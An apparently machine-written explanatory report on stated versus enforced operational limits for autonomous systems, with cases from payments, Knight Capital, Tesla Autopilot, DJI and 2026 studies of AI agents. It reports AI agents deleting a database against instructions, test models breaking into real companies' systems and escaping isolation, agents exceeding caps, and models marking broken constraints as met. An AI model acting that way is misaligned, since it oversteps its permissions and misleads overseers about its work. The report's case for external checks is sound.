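# Machine-checkable operational limits for autonomous systems and their enforcement

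## What an operational limit is

An operational limit is a bound on a measurable quantity of an autonomous system's behaviour or operating conditions. Examples include top speeds, permitted areas, daily spending totals and caps on the number of actions. Each limit has a scope, which is the set of actions or situations it covers, and a consequence when the system reaches it. Engineers have long set such limits for vehicles, trading programs and reactors, and now also set them for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other software.

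Suppose a company has an AI agent buy its supplies online. The agent compares offers, picks a merchant and pays with a company card, and nobody approves the individual purchases. The company sets two limits: at most $500 an order and at most $2,000 a day. If the agent has already spent $1,700 that day and tries to order a $400 chair, the order is within the first limit but would breach the second by bringing the day's total to $2,100. A $300 chair would pass, because it would bring the total to exactly $2,000, which "at most" allows.

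### The parts of a limit

Both limits have the same parts, though the daily one needs more of them filled in.

| Part | Order limit | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Total charge for one order, with tax and shipping | Sum of the charges for all orders in the day |
| Value and unit | 500 US dollars | 2,000 US dollars |
| Scope | Every order by this agent, at any merchant | Every order by this agent, at any merchant |
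| Time window | None; each order stands alone | One calendar day |
| Check (the program that compares quantity and value) | Is the charge at most $500? | Is the day's sum, plus this charge, at most $2,000? |
| Enforcement point (where the verdict takes effect) | The payment service, before it approves the charge | The payment service, before it approves the charge |
| Action at the limit | Decline the payment | Decline the payment |

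If *a* is the amount of the new order and *S* is the amount the agent has already spent that day, the payment goes through only when *a* ≤ 500 and *S* + *a* ≤ 2,000. After each approved payment, *S* grows by *a*. Checking the order limit requires only *a*, but checking the daily limit also requires an accurate record of *S*. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases that AI agents make on a person's behalf, includes both kinds of limit. Its *Payment Mandate* defines an "amount range" for a single payment and a "budget" for a series of payments. The budget works like the daily limit, in that the requested amount plus all earlier amounts must not exceed the maximum.

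Small gaps in the parts of a limit have large effects, and the unit is easy to get wrong. AP2 defines the maximum of the amount range as a whole number of cents, but the example below the definition uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a limit is meant to be $500, a program that reads 500 as cents refuses everything above $5, and one that reads 50000 as dollars allows a $50,000 order.

A limit also needs a precisely defined time window. Stripe, a payment company, starts every date-based interval for spending limits on the cards it issues at midnight UTC (*Issuing spending controls*), which is 7 or 8 p.m. in New York, depending on the season. An agent there with a $2,000 daily limit could spend $2,000 at 6 p.m. and another $2,000 at 9 p.m. The check would have worked as configured, but the finance department would count $4,000 for one day.

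A limit's scope is too narrow when it covers only part of what the system can do within the category being limited. For example, Stripe lets a business limit spending on one card or across all of a cardholder's cards. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, some accounts can have an agent create cards, so a $2,000 limit on one card does not cap the total spending of an agent that can get a second one.

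Even the quantity can be ambiguous, because a merchant may collect a different amount from the one the payment service approved. Stripe warns that tips and fees posted later can push spending past a limit. The company in the example therefore has to decide whether "spent" means the amount approved or the amount collected.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, divides a limit differently, rewriting each rule for an AI agent as a tuple, κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩. The letters stand for who acts, the class of action, the resource it affects, the condition that must hold, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person who owns the rule. The condition φ contains the quantity, value and time window. Evidence and owner have no row in the table above because they belong to the record that an organisation keeps about a limit. Besides denying an action, the decision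 δ can allow it, escalate it to a person, only log it, or rewrite it. Koch's procurement agent needs human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros.

An instruction such as "spend reasonably" has almost none of these parts. It gives no value or window, and it doesn't specify whether the quantity is the price of an item, the total for the day or the amount of waste. Two managers could disagree about whether an agent that spent $1,900 in a day had complied, so no program could settle the matter. Anyone with the list of charges will reach the same verdict on "at most $2,000 a day", even though it may be a worse description of what the company cares about. Koch similarly rates the 5,000-euro threshold as highly enforceable while the system runs, because the facts are available before the purchase and the rule is crisp. He gives a low rating to the requirement that supplier ranking "remain fair,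 explainable, and contestable", and assigns it to design, audits and human review.

A limit also differs from a goal. A goal such as "Find the cheapest suitable toner" ranks the options, so the agent can do better or worse at it. The $500 limit doesn't rank them, so orders for $20 and $499 pass equally. A user may set both at once. In AP2, an open mandate, which is an authorisation the user signs before the agent has settled on a purchase, records the user's "constraints and goals". The merchant and the payment parties then evaluate the constraints, but this doesn't establish whether the agent chose well among the permitted purchases.

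### Stated, monitored and enforced limits

The same $2,000 can enter a system in three grades, and the grade determines what happens to the order that breaches it.

A stated limit exists only as words that the system or its user can read, such as the sentence "Do not spend more than $2,000 a day" in the purchasing agent's instructions. The agent itself has to take the sentence into account, keep a correct total and stop spending when it reaches the limit. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for bounding the resources that agents use, uses the term "soft enforcement" for prompts that tell the agent how much of its budget remains so that it can regulate itself. This report still counts that as a stated limit, because nothing outside the agent applies it. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending bounds for agents, cites a July 2025 case in which an agent acknowledged an instruction not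 to touch a production database and then deleted the database.

With a monitored limit, a program checks the action and reports the result to a person, but doesn't stop the action. When the day's total passes $2,000, the program e-mails the finance manager, and the purchase of the chair still goes through. Cloud providers sell this grade of limit as a budget alert. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*, a tutorial for companies whose engineers use AI models, describes an alert at $300 a month that notifies the administrators while requests "keep flowing". An alert's usefulness depends on how quickly the reader responds and how likely it is that the action can be undone. It works well for a bill that grows over weeks but badly for a payment that nobody can reverse.

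A limit is enforced when a mechanism outside the deciding component stops or changes an action that would breach it. Here the payment service declines the $400 order regardless of the agent's instructions or what it concluded from them. Fastly's tutorial sets both an alert and an enforced limit on the same engineer's access key. At $400, the key stops routing requests until the next month unless an administrator raises or removes the limit. Using both is sensible because the alert gives people time to react before the block interrupts their work.

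An enforced limit can have a known error, and whoever sets its value has to allow for that error. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses a service once its estimated cost exceeds the budget. Cost figures arrive late and requests already under way run to completion. The customer pays for the overshoot, so Google advises setting the budget slightly below the real ceiling. Stripe's totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. In the worst case, an agent that places a $500 order every five seconds could get six orders, or $3,000, through a $2,000 limit before the total catches up. Limits on tokens, which measure how much text a language model has processed, can also be overshot. *Agent Contracts* notes that the total for a call to a model is known only after the call ends, so a monitor that acts between calls can stop the next call but cannot interrupt the one that overspends.

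Enforcing a limit can also block requests that a team needs. *APEX* (2026) tested spending rules for agents that pay for access to online services. The rules cut total spending by 27.3 percent compared with a set-up that had payments but no rules, and only 52.8 percent of requests succeeded. The paper attributes the low rate to intended refusals of requests that would have exceeded the budget, which is a fair explanation.

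A company can tell an agent about a limit, enforce the limit, or do both. Companies tend to do both, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the agent's behaviour. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes an experiment with coding agents that varies the two separately. Its hypothesis is that an agent that knows its budget will waste less of it, based on research showing that people regulate their effort towards an explicit target when they can track their progress. If so, telling an agent its limit has some use even when the limit is enforced, because an agent that knows about the $2,000 limit can buy the urgent items first.

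### Limits in other systems, and the operational design domain

Speed is the plainest example in road vehicles. UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate within a lane without the driver's input. The original text, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), limits their operating speed to 60 km/h, which makes them mainly useful in traffic jams. RDW's *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority, gives 130 km/h for the later version, which also permits lane changes. The later version raised the value of the speed limit but kept the same quantity, unit and check.

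The usual example for drones is height. European rules keep most small drones within 120 metres of the ground. This limit is stated when a pilot has only read the rule, and enforced when the flight controller stops the climb at that height. In trading, a 2010 US rule requires brokers to check orders against preset credit or capital thresholds before the orders reach an exchange, so the broker can stop a faulty program's order. For AI agents, limits often count actions. Fastly's tutorial caps each engineer's key at 500 requests a minute, well above normal use, to catch an agent that starts many copies of itself across a large codebase.

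Most of these limits bound what the system does. Others bound the conditions around it, and for an automated vehicle the set of those conditions is the operational design domain (ODD): the road types, areas, speeds, weather and times of day for which the manufacturer designed the system. Regulation 157 shows how such a set looks in practice. A driver may activate lane keeping only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists, and only where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. With the speed limit of the original version, that gives three conditions:

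- road type: closed to pedestrians and cyclists
- barrier between directions: present
- speed: at most 60 km/h

All three conditions must hold at once. Two are categories and the third is a number, but a program can test each one if the car has a map or sensor that supplies the necessary information.

The conditions in an ODD can depend on one another. A car might be fit for 130 km/h on a dry road but only 80 km/h in heavy rain, so separate limits on speed and rain would either permit too much or forbid too much. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the accompanying guidance made two months earlier by a research group at the University of Warwick, replaces the word "parameters" with "attributes and their respective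 values" because dependencies exist between the values as well as between the attributes. Dedicated languages exist for writing ODD conditions.

An ODD also defines the only conditions under which the manufacturer's promise holds. A UN regulation on driver assistance, as published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, reserves the term "automated driving system" for systems that can manage every situation reasonably expected within their ODD without further input from the driver. A payment service can refuse an order, but a car cannot stop the rain, so a limit on conditions has to act on the car's own behaviour, for instance by slowing it down or keeping the automated mode off. The purchasing agent could also have limits on conditions. Stripe's controls can restrict a card to certain merchant categories and countries, which limits where the agent may shop, regardless of how much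 it spends.

### Separating the decision from the check

In every enforced limit above, one component decides what to do and a different one checks the result. The purchasing agent chooses the chair, and the payment service compares $2,100 with the $2,000 limit. The payment service needs only the amount, the running total and the ability to decline the payment, so it is much simpler than the agent and much easier to test.

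AP2 bases its whole procedure on this division. When no human is present, the user approves a set of constraints beforehand, the shopping agent assembles a purchase, and the merchant and the party that releases the payment credential each check the purchase against those constraints. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code, which gives the same answer to the same input, even if the merchant uses a language model to communicate. The specification treats the agent as "a potential attacker", which covers both an agent that someone has manipulated and one that has made a mistake.

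The division of roles in AP2 is incomplete, since one company may play several of them or all of them. AP2 also forbids the shopping agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, to keep it from approving several purchases on one authorisation. This rule relies on the agent to comply, although the procedure exists to constrain the agent. Unless a verifier also tracks earlier uses, the rule is not enforced as the system's other limits are. Designs for separate checkers differ mainly in how they deal with such gaps.

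A separate check also still works when the agent is replaced. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of how AI models handle payments, asked models to pay again for data they had already bought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A company that switched from one to the other would see very different purchasing decisions under the same instructions, but the payment service would still decline at $2,000.

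Separation matters more the faster a system acts and the more often it acts unwatched. An agent that places a $400 order every ten seconds reaches $2,000 within a minute, before anyone has opened an alert. An unwatched agent that stays within its limit in 99.9 percent of 1,000 daily decisions still breaks it about once a day, with no person there to stop the payment.

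## Cases in which a limit was stated but not enforced

Suppose an auditor asks the company whether its purchasing agent stays below $2,000 a day, and the finance manager answers yes. Her answer depends on what keeps the spending below that limit. If the payment service enforces it, the service declines any order that would take the day's total past $2,000, and she can test this by submitting one. If a program only monitors the limit, she is relying on somebody to read the alert and stop the agent before much more money goes out. A drill would show how long that takes. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, she is relying on the agent to follow them. It may well do so, but she can't know how often unless someone has counted.

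A record with no violations doesn't show that a stated limit works. If a company needs $900 of supplies a day, its agent will stay below a $2,000 daily limit for months, whether or not the instruction has any effect. Only days when the agent had a reason to spend more than $2,000 would test the instruction, and there may not have been any.

A measured compliance rate would be better evidence, but it is only an average. Software that usually stays within a limit can still breach it many times in a row by repeating the same error.

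### Knight Capital's $2 million limit

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the router kept sending smaller orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, the trouble began with a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter had originally stopped this function once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still stopped. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the router's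 eight servers. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on the old function, so orders carrying that flag started the old function on the eighth server, where no working counter could stop it.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which led to over 4 million executions for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with net long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, and lost over $460 million on these positions.

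Trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. No automated control used that limit, so the router kept sending orders as the account filled up. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales totaled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, that is about $2.5 million a second, so a control that stopped the router when the account reached its limit would have been triggered almost at once. It might have acted late, because Knight's position reports lagged when volumes were high, but even a one-minute delay would have kept the position to about 2 percent of its final size.

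When the market opened, senior staff watched a large position build up in the account on PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk. PMON showed positions only after the trades had taken place, and it raised no automatic alerts. It didn't display the limits either, so only a viewer who already knew the $2 million limit could see that the account had passed it. The account held positions from several sources, so the staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. While they looked for the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function then started on those servers too.

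Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails that named the router and the old function. These could have served as a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff who received them generally didn't review them.

For some strategies of one trading group, Knight had an automatic shutdown that stopped trading at preset profit-and-loss limits. Knight's reviews had not covered whether its other limits also stopped trading automatically. In its first assessment under the 2010 market access rule, the compliance department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended. PMON could pass such a review without stopping orders, because nobody intended it to stop them. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC held that this was not the same as certifying that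 the controls complied.

### Tesla Autopilot's road conditions

At Knight, no program used the limit. Tesla's cars had much of the information needed to apply a limit, but Tesla left the decision to the driver.

Tesla's Autopilot is a set of features that control a car's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane. It is a Level 2 system on the scale of SAE International, a standards body, which means that the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. Before they could use automatic steering, drivers had to acknowledge an on-screen message that it was designed for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. The owner's manual for the Model X contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations.

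On 7 May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The highway had cross-traffic, so the car was outside the conditions Tesla had stated for Autopilot. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, asked Tesla and other manufacturers to build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

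The second death, in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, is a less clear example. A Model X steered out of its lane into the wedge of road between the highway and an exit, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The lane markings were faded, but this was a divided highway. In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the NTSB blamed the system's limitations and the driver's distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It also found that the car monitored his attention poorly. Autopilot measured attention by the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and on that road it allowed three minutes without any force before the first warning.

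According to the NTSB, Autopilot did enforce some limits. On a road with a centre divider, it went no faster than 90 mph. On a road without one, it went at most 5 mph above the speed limit it had read from signs. The software could therefore tell the two kinds of road apart, but it steered on both, and drivers could switch it on wherever it detected lane markings.

Five other manufacturers told the NTSB what they were doing about the 2017 recommendation. Tesla never formally replied, but according to the NTSB, the company said that "operational design domain limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where to use them. Tesla also said that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

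Even if that last claim is true, its value depends on how often drivers stay attentive. The NTSB asked Tesla for any studies of drivers' habits while Autopilot was on. Tesla's lawyer answered that "we don't have any data analysis on user habits" and that the company based its views on engineering experience, complaints, incident reviews and similar sources. Yet according to the NTSB, Tesla had collected a large set of driving data that could have answered the question. The NTSB also cites research finding that people are poor at supervising automation and become complacent when it works reliably for long periods.

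In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway, in Delray Beach, Florida, and the crash was again fatal. More than 34 side roads and private driveways met the highway within the surrounding five miles. In February 2020, the NTSB classed Tesla's response to its recommendation as unacceptable. It also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, which had said it had no plans for a method to verify that manufacturers build in such safeguards.

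NHTSA later investigated Autopilot itself. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes, of which 467 fell into three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to
- 145 in which the car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road
- 111 in which the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident

Misuse that Tesla could have foreseen apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the timing for 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of them the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact. In one fatal crash, in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed on a road with cross-traffic struck the side of a truck turning across its path. The crash closely resembled the one in Williston seven years earlier.

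These crash counts don't measure what share of drivers kept to the stated conditions, and that share was still unknown after the investigation. NHTSA also warned that gaps in Tesla's data make the rate of Autopilot crashes uncertain.

Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that mainly improved the warnings. Teslarati quoted part of its text, which provides for suspending drivers who repeatedly fail to show that they are in charge of the car. The same passage mentions using automatic steering outside controlled-access highways, so the update evidently still allowed this.

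In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and, on the same day, opened another into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the recall update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. In a test with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in how soon the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Tesla has since updated almost 99 percent of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

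The product's name undermined its warnings. NHTSA thought "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. In December 2025, California found Tesla's use of the name in marketing misleading, and Tesla stopped using it there to avoid having its licences suspended (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had already discontinued Autopilot itself in January 2026. The change applies to new cars in the US and Canada, and existing owners keep the software, according to AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026).

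Regulators have meanwhile turned to Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a driver's supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA moved its investigation of FSD in about 3.2 million vehicles to the stage that typically precedes a recall (CNA, *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths, based on federal filings. The filings report that Autopilot or FSD was engaged, which doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

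### DJI's change from blocks to warnings

In 2013, the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI introduced geofencing, which uses software to compare a drone's GPS position with a map of restricted areas. At the edge of a restricted area, the system would warn the pilot and stop the drone from entering (Fortune, 2015). DJI stopped enforcing this limit in the US with an update released on 13 January 2025. The blocked zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots see an alert and can fly on. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, DJI no longer prevents flights at sites such as airports, power plants and the White House.

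DJI (2025) said it built the system when consumer drones were new and formal rules were sparse. Since then, aviation authorities have published official maps, and pilots have become more aware of the rules. Authorities can also use Remote ID to identify drones in the air, which makes enforcement easier. DJI added that the change returns control to operators, who bear the final responsibility for their flights. It had started making the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

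Some of these arguments are persuasive. The update replaced DJI's own map with the official one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so pilots now see the boundaries that legally apply to them. They still need the FAA's authorisation to fly in a warning zone. Remote ID is a weaker reason for removing the block. It helps an authority find an operator who has entered a zone, and it may deter people who expect to be caught, but it cannot keep a drone out of an aircraft's path as a block at the boundary can.

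DJI's notice has no figures on how many flights the blocks had stopped, how many of those flights were lawful, or how often pilots in Europe turned back at a warning during the first year. With these figures, aviation authorities could judge whether warnings protect an airport about as well as blocks do. DJI's case, like Tesla's, depends on users obeying the limits, but their compliance has not been measured.

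### AI test environments with an unintended internet connection

*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic became the second major AI developer that month to disclose that models under test had broken into a real organisation's systems. The first was OpenAI, whose models had escaped from an isolated environment. OpenAI's enforced boundary had failed, whereas in Anthropic's case the boundary was missing.

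Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns tests of hacking ability in which a model has to find information hidden in a simulated network. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

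The sentence about internet access described a block that both companies believed was in place, but it didn't forbid anything. Similarly, a reader of Knight's files might have believed that $2 million was the most the 33 Account could hold. The sentence also made matters worse, because the models had been told they had no connection and so took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks that telling them about the connection might have changed their behaviour.

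The three models involved responded differently to signs that the targets were real. One recognised that they were real and carried on, another reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from these three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

The incidents were also hard to notice. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had detected anything. Only six of the runs were involved, so someone reading 300 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 1 percent chance of seeing any of them. Testing the machines for a connection before the first run would have been far quicker, and Anthropic lists such validation among the measures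 that would have helped.

### Reasons to state a limit without enforcing it

Stated limits influence people who are willing to cooperate. The driver in Mountain View was using a phone issued by his employer, so the NTSB looked at what employers' rules achieve. In a 2018 comparison of company fleets, those that banned phone use at the wheel had measurably fewer crashes, and those that also used technology to disable the phones had considerably fewer still. Companies with strict policies may also be more careful in other ways, so the bans may not explain the whole difference, but the results are consistent with the idea that a technical block stops more drivers from using their phones than a rule alone.

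Public bans have a less encouraging record. By the time of the NTSB's report, 48 US states prohibited texting while driving, yet crashes involving phones killed an average of more than 420 people a year from 2013 to 2017, with no significant change. In California, which has some of the strictest laws and campaigns to enforce them, the share of drivers whom observers saw distracted by a device rose from 3.58 percent in 2017 to 4.52 percent in 2018. More than 95 percent were not distracted by a device when observed, although some of them may have been at other points in the trip, so harm can continue even when most people follow a rule most of the time.

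Clear instructions are worth writing for AI agents too. Anthropic thinks its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope. The company hasn't published a test of this, but such an instruction takes almost no effort to write. How reliably agents follow such instructions needs to be measured.

Stating a limit also helps to assign responsibility. If the finance department has written "at most $2,000 a day", nobody can later argue that $3,000 was within the rules, and an investigator knows what to compare the charges with. DJI relies on this when it says that the operator is ultimately responsible, as Tesla did when it left the choice of road to the driver. But a manufacturer can't always pass responsibility to the user. NHTSA's guidance, as the NTSB quotes it, allows the regulator to treat a system as an unreasonable risk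 if it fails to account for foreseeable inattention by its driver. The threat of blame is even less of a deterrent with an AI agent. Nobody can fine the agent or take away its licence, so the person who answers for a breach wasn't involved in the decision.

The best argument for leaving a limit unenforced is that it allows for judgement. A block also applies to cases that its designers didn't foresee or cannot recognise. Fortune pointed out in 2015 that an airline might have its own reasons to use drones, which a geofence around an airport would obstruct. The purchasing agent might find a $520 spare part that would restart a production line. If the limit were only stated, a sensible agent could buy the part, but nothing would stop an agent that had misread the part number from buying the wrong one.

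An enforced limit can often allow exceptions. A Tesla driver could exceed Autopilot's speed cap by pressing the accelerator, and the car slowed to the cap again once the driver released the pedal. The NTSB similarly recommended that phones automatically disable distracting functions in a moving car but still work in an emergency. But making the block optional removes most of its effect. Apple offered iPhone owners a feature that holds back calls and messages while they drive, and a survey found that only about one in five had set it to turn on automatically.

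A company that only states a limit can therefore show what the rule was, who knew about it and who has to answer for a breach. It can reasonably expect fewer breaches than with no rule, though it cannot say how many fewer. That is enough where a breach costs little or is easy to undo, as when an agent goes $40 over a monthly stationery budget. But a stated limit does not establish the most that the agent can spend in a day, which depends on what would actually stop the payments, such as the credit line on the company card. If that credit line is $25,000, the finance manager should give the auditor that figure as the maximum.

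## How often AI agents keep limits they are only told

In 2026, several research groups gave language-model agents limits in words and counted how often the agents broke them. Violation rates ranged from zero to 100 percent, and the same model can have either rate depending on the task.

### Breaches counted in four studies

Of the limits tested, caps on how often an agent may use its tools most resemble a daily budget. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks that required calling software tools. Each task had an average of seven kinds of constraint. Some capped the total number of tool calls, the calls to a particular tool or the number of exchanges. Others concerned the order of the calls, the form of their inputs, or the length and content of the final answer. A program checked every step against the constraints and notified the model of any violation.

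Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87 percent. GPT-5.2 solved the largest share of tasks without breaking any constraint, at 18 percent. The models did worst on the caps and on the requirements for the final answer, and the caps they exceeded most often were those on the number of tool calls. These caps were achievable, because the researchers had fitted them to a worked solution of each task.

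"More than half" is the share of cases with at least one breach, so the breach rate for any one limit can be much lower. A model that kept each of seven constraints 90 percent of the time, independently, would complete about 48 percent of cases (0.9⁷) without a breach. The figure also includes attempted calls above the cap, which the program discarded. Without that program, an agent that behaved the same way would have made those calls.

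In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) tested whether agents break rules about who may receive which information. In their test, PhantomPolicy, five models worked as office assistants that could send e-mails, share files and delete messages. In one case, a user asks the assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. One of the files is a staffing document meant only for management and the personnel department, but nothing the assistant can see reveals this. The test has 60 risky cases like this one and 60 harmless ones, and people reviewed what each model did in every case.

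Without the company's rules in the prompt, the models committed violations in 286 of 300 risky cases. With general rules in the prompt, that fell to 122. The improvement varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still committing violations in 15 of its 60 risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, in 51. Declining or hedging also counted as avoiding a violation, so some of the improvement may come from models doing less.

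Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, put eight models in charge of simulated business decisions, such as trading for a fund, setting wages and pricing services on a platform. About a third of the 828 cases test numeric rules based on real regulations, including a minimum wage and a cap on any one asset's share of a portfolio. A program reads the wage or trade size from the agent's action, so scoring these cases takes no judgement. The rate excludes cases where the agent takes no action, so an agent can't improve its score by doing nothing.

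The share of actions that broke a numeric rule ranged from 2.7 percent for GLM-5 to 54.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that companies can run on their own machines. The share was 3.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and ranged from 18 to 29 percent for the other five models.

When a user asked for a trade above the portfolio cap, none of the eight models made it. When the agents had only a target return to meet, two models exceeded the cap in more than 90 percent of cases and two others in more than 30 percent. A company that tests its purchasing agent by asking it to overspend could therefore see it pass every test and still learn little about whether it would overspend when the office needs a lot of supplies.

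An agent that breaks a limit may have lost track of it. Kruthof (2026) tested this explanation in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, using seven models and 2,116 conversations. The models wrote research proposals from briefs that contained five to eight hard constraints, such as resource limits and minimum sample sizes. In some conversations, the user then spent several turns asking for more, such as a more novel idea or another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model in a separate request to restate the constraints.

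The models restated the constraints almost perfectly, but their proposals still departed from them. Kruthof measures how often, in conversations under pressure, a model could restate the constraints but didn't fully respect them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, every model's rate was higher, ranging from 42.1 to 98.7 percent.

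The judges differ so much because many proposals stretch a constraint without plainly breaking it. Human raters checked 109 of the proposals and found outright violations in 7.7 percent of those written in a single turn and 36.6 percent of those written under pressure. The proposals are only text, and an agent might take more care with a payment. Still, the disagreement illustrates a practical advantage of numeric limits, since checking whether $2,100 exceeds $2,000 does not require the interpretation needed to decide whether a study design is "minimal".

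Kruthof also examined the checklists at the end of the models' proposals. In 229 instances, a model's checklist included a constraint that its proposal had stretched or broken. The models marked 223 of these as met and none as broken. If a purchasing agent ends its daily report with "budget respected", the finance manager should check the charges herself rather than rely on that line.

### Telling compared with checking

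These counts show how agents behave when they know a limit, but not how much a separate check would add. Two other studies directly compare telling agents a limit with enforcing it through a separate check.

In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) studied instruction files, which software teams write for coding agents. Such a file might forbid a command, prescribe a coding style or prohibit one part of a program from using another. Sharma had a model compile one for each of 12 open-source projects from the project's existing documentation, then had GPT-5.2 attempt 300 repairs under three arrangements.

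| Arrangement | Repairs with no remaining violation |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the file | 67.0% |
| The agent reads the file, and a second model criticises its work | 50.3% |
| The agent reads the file, and programs derived from it check its work | 88.3% |

The agent fixed 57.3 percent of the bugs with the programs and 53.0 percent with only the file, so the programs didn't interfere with the task.

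The 88.3 percent is probably too high. Sharma scored all three arrangements with the same programs that had guided the agent in the third, and an agent that sees a test's results while it works will tend to do well on that test. People who examined 384 violations that the programs had flagged in the projects' existing code judged about one in six to be a false alarm.

The result for the critic, Claude Opus 4.5, is doubtful for another reason. Sharma reports that, with the critic's advice, the programs found 151 of 300 repairs clean, with an average of 1.01 violations. He then gives exactly the same numbers for the critic's own verdict on those repairs, so one set may be a copy of the other. If the numbers are the critic's, the study doesn't show that criticism made compliance worse. By the critic's standards the advice helped, since the critic passed only 29.2 percent of the repairs the agent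 had made without it.

ContextCov intercepts forbidden commands before they run, and no violations of that type remained. All the remaining violations concerned the source code, where ContextCov reports a fault and the agent has up to five rounds to correct it, so compliance still depends on the agent.

In the other comparison, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026, *PowerLens*) had Gemini-2.5-Flash adjust a phone's settings to save battery. The system's hard limits depend on what the user is doing. For example, the phone must keep its most accurate location mode while a navigation app is open, and brightness may not exceed 512 on a scale up to 4,096 when the battery falls below 10 percent. The share of the model's proposed actions that violated a limit was 17.0 percent before checking and 0.59 percent after.

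The model that plans the settings receives these limits in its prompt, with an instruction never to violate the critical ones. When Feng and colleagues ran the system without the check for comparison, about one action in six broke a limit. If they removed only the check, the model still had those limits in its prompt. The violation rate was highest for video meetings, at 28.6 percent, where the model often tried to save power on things the meeting needed.

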